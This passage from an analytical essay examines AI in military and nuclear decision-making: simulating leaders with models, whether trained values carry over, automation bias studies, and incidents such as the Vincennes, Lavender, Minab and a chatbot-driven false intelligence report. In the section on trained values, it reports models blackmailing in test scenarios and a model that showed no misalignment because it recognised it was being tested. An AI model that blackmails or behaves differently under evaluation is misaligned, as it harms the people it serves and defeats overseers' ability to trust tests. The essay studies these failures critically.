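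Kim Jong Un won't give an interview, however, so a model of him has to rely on propaganda and foreigners' guesses. Around 1960 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. A model built from his speeches would have simulated a leader who had far more missiles and therefore much less reason to be nervous.

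Famous crises are a poor test of such a model, which may predict that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles only because its training data records that he did. Sounding like a particular leader is also poor evidence that the model would decide as that leader would, since the characters described for the players made so little difference to the decisions in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. Role-play is probably most useful for suggesting motives that an analyst hadn't considered, where a wrong guess does little harm.

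### Whether trained values carry over

A model trained on examples of good values may not act on them in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the values sometimes carried over and sometimes didn't. Training on temptations like the ones in the test made the model misbehave less on that test but didn't improve its results on broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

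The benefit of training on advice carried over to the broader audits. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories that weren't about blackmail, cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefit also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens, while Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that worked on a handful of tests, mostly with small and medium-sized models. They say they don't fully understand why those methods worked.

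Good scores can also be misleading. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in some of Anthropic's tests, but it had realised that they were tests. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario was published, though such models could still guess that the situation was staged.

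They also suggest that values fail to carry over because, where safety training leaves a gap, the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text. On this theory, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI system in such a story would. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Computers in thrillers usually handle nuclear weapons badly, so a model might do the same if it received a warning of incoming missiles, which resembles the opening of a thriller.

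### The decision nobody can rehearse

A decision to launch nuclear weapons is the hardest test of trained values because it is so far from anything in training and nobody can check the answer beforehand. Value systems that agree on every ordinary case can diverge there, as the two explanations of the officer's air strikes did in the remote valley. Pressure can also change a model's behaviour. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost most of its restraint when it faced a deadline, which a test without deadlines would have missed.

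Testing a model in many simulated crises gives only limited assurance about how it would act in a real one. If it makes no terrible decision in 1,000 simulations, its true rate of terrible decisions could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that the real crisis resembles the simulated ones. If it doesn't, the simulations may provide almost no evidence of how the model would act.

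Developers could include extreme decisions in training. The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including choices such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world. It warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. For example, every missile warning in training would be fake, and a model that noticed might treat a real one as fake too. That would ruin the model's value as a deterrent, though it could also spare people living near the targets.

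No president has rehearsed this decision for real either, and human values don't always carry over to extreme situations. The policemen Browning studied had lived ordinary lives before they shot villagers. But there is a long record of how people behave in such situations, some of it dreadful, and a new president is at least human, like the people in that record. It is much less clear which past cases can guide predictions about a new model.

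How good a machine's values need to be also depends on what it can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a sensible decision to delegate weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires near-perfect values. A triage system with slightly wrong priorities may treat two casualties in the wrong order. That error is serious, but a medic can step in and change the order, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

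## Human judgement when machines advise it

A medic can correct a machine's triage mistake only if he notices it. Governments that promise human control assume that a president or a targeting officer would also notice a machine's mistakes. People do catch such mistakes, sometimes at the last moment, but they also accept false reports from machines, misread true ones, and make many errors when no machine is involved.

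### Biases that favour hawks

Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that common psychological biases make leaders too ready to fight. They listed the biases psychologists had documented and were startled to find that every one favoured hawks, people inclined to use force and suspicious of concessions.

One bias makes people risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one. Suppose people must choose between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most take the gamble, although it costs $900 on average. A government that is losing a war has a similar choice between accepting defeat and fighting on with a small chance of winning. Kahneman and Renshon thought this bias keeps leaders fighting after a war has become hopeless.

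People also think less of an offer because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Jewish Israelis a real peace proposal by the Israeli government. Those who believed Palestinians had written it liked it less.

The list may be incomplete. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that people blame someone more for doing harm than for letting it happen. A leader who feels this way has a reason not to strike. Kahneman and Renshon also accepted that hawks are sometimes right, as they were in Britain before the Second World War.

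*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, reports three large experiments in which groups were as biased as individuals, whether one member decided or all of them did. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. The participants weren't ministers, but the results are a reason to doubt that a cabinet would cancel out its members' biases.

A program that multiplies each loss by its probability will accept the certain loss of $890. A language model might copy the human preference instead. *Artificial Instinct*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which the human group kept escalating with China while the AI system played defensively. The result shows that people aren't always the more cautious side, but it comes from a single exercise whose organisers worried about the system's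 reliability.

### How automation bias develops

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can grow out of sensible behaviour. Suppose an analyst gets a program that flags suspicious vehicles. In the first week she checks every flag against the original video and finds that the program is nearly always right. Each check takes ten minutes and the queue is growing, so she starts checking only the flags that look odd. One day the program flags an ambulance as a missile carrier, and she passes the flag on without checking the video because nothing about it looks odd.

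Psychologists call this an error of commission, because she acted on wrong advice. She would make an error of omission if she stopped watching the video and missed a missile carrier that the program hadn't flagged.

Suppose the program is wrong about one flag in 100, and the analyst catches half the errors among the flags she checks. If she checks them all, five errors in every 1,000 flags get through. If she checks one in ten and approves the rest unchecked, 9.5 get through, compared with ten if she weren't there, though her superiors could still say truthfully that a human had approved every target.

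More accurate machines can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Total errors may still fall. If the improved program were wrong only once in 1,000 flags, it would do better with no checking than the old program did with full checking.

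Relying on a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine that is accurate enough to trust, is called algorithm aversion.

### Experiments with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed team-mate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The team-mate was either well tested or still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

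Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew least about AI changed their answer after receiving its advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew somewhat more and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this.

The differences are fairly small, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice.

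In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| | Members of the public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
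| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row allow for differences in skill, so the cadets didn't resist bad advice merely because they were better at recognising aircraft. As sensible officers should, they also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training explains the result, but they can't prove it.

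They conclude from the last row that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because the number of rounds suggests that they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the participant already agreed with it. A cadet who was already right, received matching advice from the AI and changed nothing would then count as having rejected that advice.

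Experts have done much worse in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only 46%. The radiologists saw the suggestion together with the scan, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer first, which may explain part of the difference.

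None of these experiments involved a senior officer weighing an attack. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. But the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI and did not test how they responded to AI advice.

Machine advice can also improve people's work. In one of the US Air Force's DASH planning experiments, people working with AI dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many solutions with no loss of quality, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

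### Iran Air 655

In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes misread accurate information from the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. They also said it was transmitting a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although Aegis had recorded a civilian code. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, since the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

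Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. That probably overstates what the system did. Aegis supplied data that fitted an airliner, but people had to make the identification. The large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so somebody had to read successive altitudes off a small display. Some later analysts think the system had also given the airliner's original track number to a distant aircraft that really was descending. If so, anyone who looked up the old number would have got the other aircraft's data.

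During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to the established practice of leaving it on automated settings. Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the people on the airliner, but would not have prevented these deaths.

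### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses this as an example of people acting as a "rubber stamp". The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack.

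The database's existence is undisputed, but accounts differ on how long the checks lasted. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders had decided to require before an attack.

If +972's figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people whom the system had wrongly marked, and checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people made the main decision, which was how many mistakes to accept. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, commanders set the payoffs and the machine applied them. Human control would then have worked as intended, but that is hardly more reassuring than if it had failed.

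### The 2026 war with Iran and the school in Minab

US forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to find and rank targets in Iran. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude. Before the Iran war, an American army corps had used Maven to do with 20 people work that had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to Kahn and colleagues. Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

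American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The War on the Rocks essay calculates that this left 86 seconds for each decision. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar concerns from a hearing in Washington. The essay's calculation assumes that one person made every decision in turn, beginning only when the war began. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and staffs had presumably chosen many of the targets months earlier.

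Choosing targets early is risky because a building's use can change. The first day's targets included a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, which American forces hit probably because of outdated data. The strike killed at least 168 people, most of them children, according to Arab News. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The change suggests that the company saw a weakness, but not that the weakness caused this strike.

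Outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. Reviewers missed the error because their databases still showed the embassy at its old address. More reviewers, human or machine, would have helped little if they had all consulted the same databases.

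### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN revealed that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. The report described the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the planned operation, when they discovered the error.

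Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. One source said the incident "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about what China would have done.

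Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the analyst may instead have doubted the answer and lacked time to check it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing.

The second use of AI may have been more dangerous because it put a chatbot's guess into a format that officials were used to trusting. The officials planning the operation apparently did not know to ask whether a chatbot had been used. They would have had an earlier warning under the European Leadership Network's proposed standard that leaders should know when an assessment came from AI.

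### What a person needs in order to refuse

Many critics conclude from such cases that involving a person in the decision adds little unless that person has time, information and the authority to refuse. The officials in the Chinese case only just had all three. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority, and his ship had accurate data, but he had very little time to find out that his crew had misread it.

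Officers with the formal authority to reject a system's recommendation may still feel pressure to approve it, because they can say the system suggested it if it proves bad, but have to explain why the enemy got away if they refuse a good one. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that people who feel less responsible for mistakes may become more willing to use force, though nobody has measured this effect in a war.

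Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that commanders who mostly approve a machine's decisions may gradually lose the ability to judge them, because commanders develop intuition by making decisions themselves. If every headquarters uses the same model, there may be nobody left who sees what it missed. The argument fits what psychologists know about practice and feedback, but it rests more on Clausewitz than on data about officers.

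Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a better possible outcome, in which AI handles technical details and leaves people more time for strategy and the law of war. The War on the Rocks essay shows how they might use that time. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. If the target is an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire, killing him might be lawful but could still ruin the talks, and the targeting system may contain no record of them.

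### Will leaders hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders will never hand their most serious decisions to a machine, because politicians have too much confidence in their own judgement and dictators are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little military reason to automate a nuclear launch. They usually choose nuclear targets in advance, whereas they need AI to find moving targets among thousands of objects. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions.

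On this view, AI matters mostly because of how it affects the people who decide. It can mislead them with forged images or bad analysis, make them fear falling behind a rival, and help guide weapons that leave them less time to decide. According to the essay, hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around radar, could leave less than ten minutes for a nuclear decision, down from between 15 and 30. This estimate may be too pessimistic for a country with early-warning satellites, which would still detect the launch. Such a country would mainly have less time to confirm the attack by radar, the check that exposed earlier false alarms.

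The argument is convincing about nuclear launch, where the governments' pledges are consistent with it, but less convincing about advice. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would blindly follow a machine against his own judgement, but a false report can shape that judgement before he knows a machine was involved. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship made their own decision after reading what looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

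### Remedies

The evidence for training is encouraging but weak. The cadets did better than the public, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so their training may not explain the difference. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it most, a one-day introduction could even worsen officers' judgement by making them trust it too much.

Better evidence supports changing how people receive the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants simply got its recommendation with an explanation. Others had to choose first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These requirements reduced reliance on bad advice more than the explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave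 the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Armed forces that buy AI to save time may also dislike these designs.

*AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends appointing an officer in military units to promote responsible use of AI and record its failures, as the services already do for accidents. There is no direct evidence yet that this reduces errors, but the records would at least show how common they are. One of CNN's sources said the false report about the ship was not an isolated case. Officials also said no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

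The War on the Rocks essay proposes using a second AI system to challenge the first one's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could work well if the second system has different information. But if both rely on the same outdated record that lists a school as a military building, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Armed forces could also measure whether their human checks work. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could similarly add false targets to its machine's recommendations and count how many its officers reject, provided it could reliably remove the rest before anybody fired.
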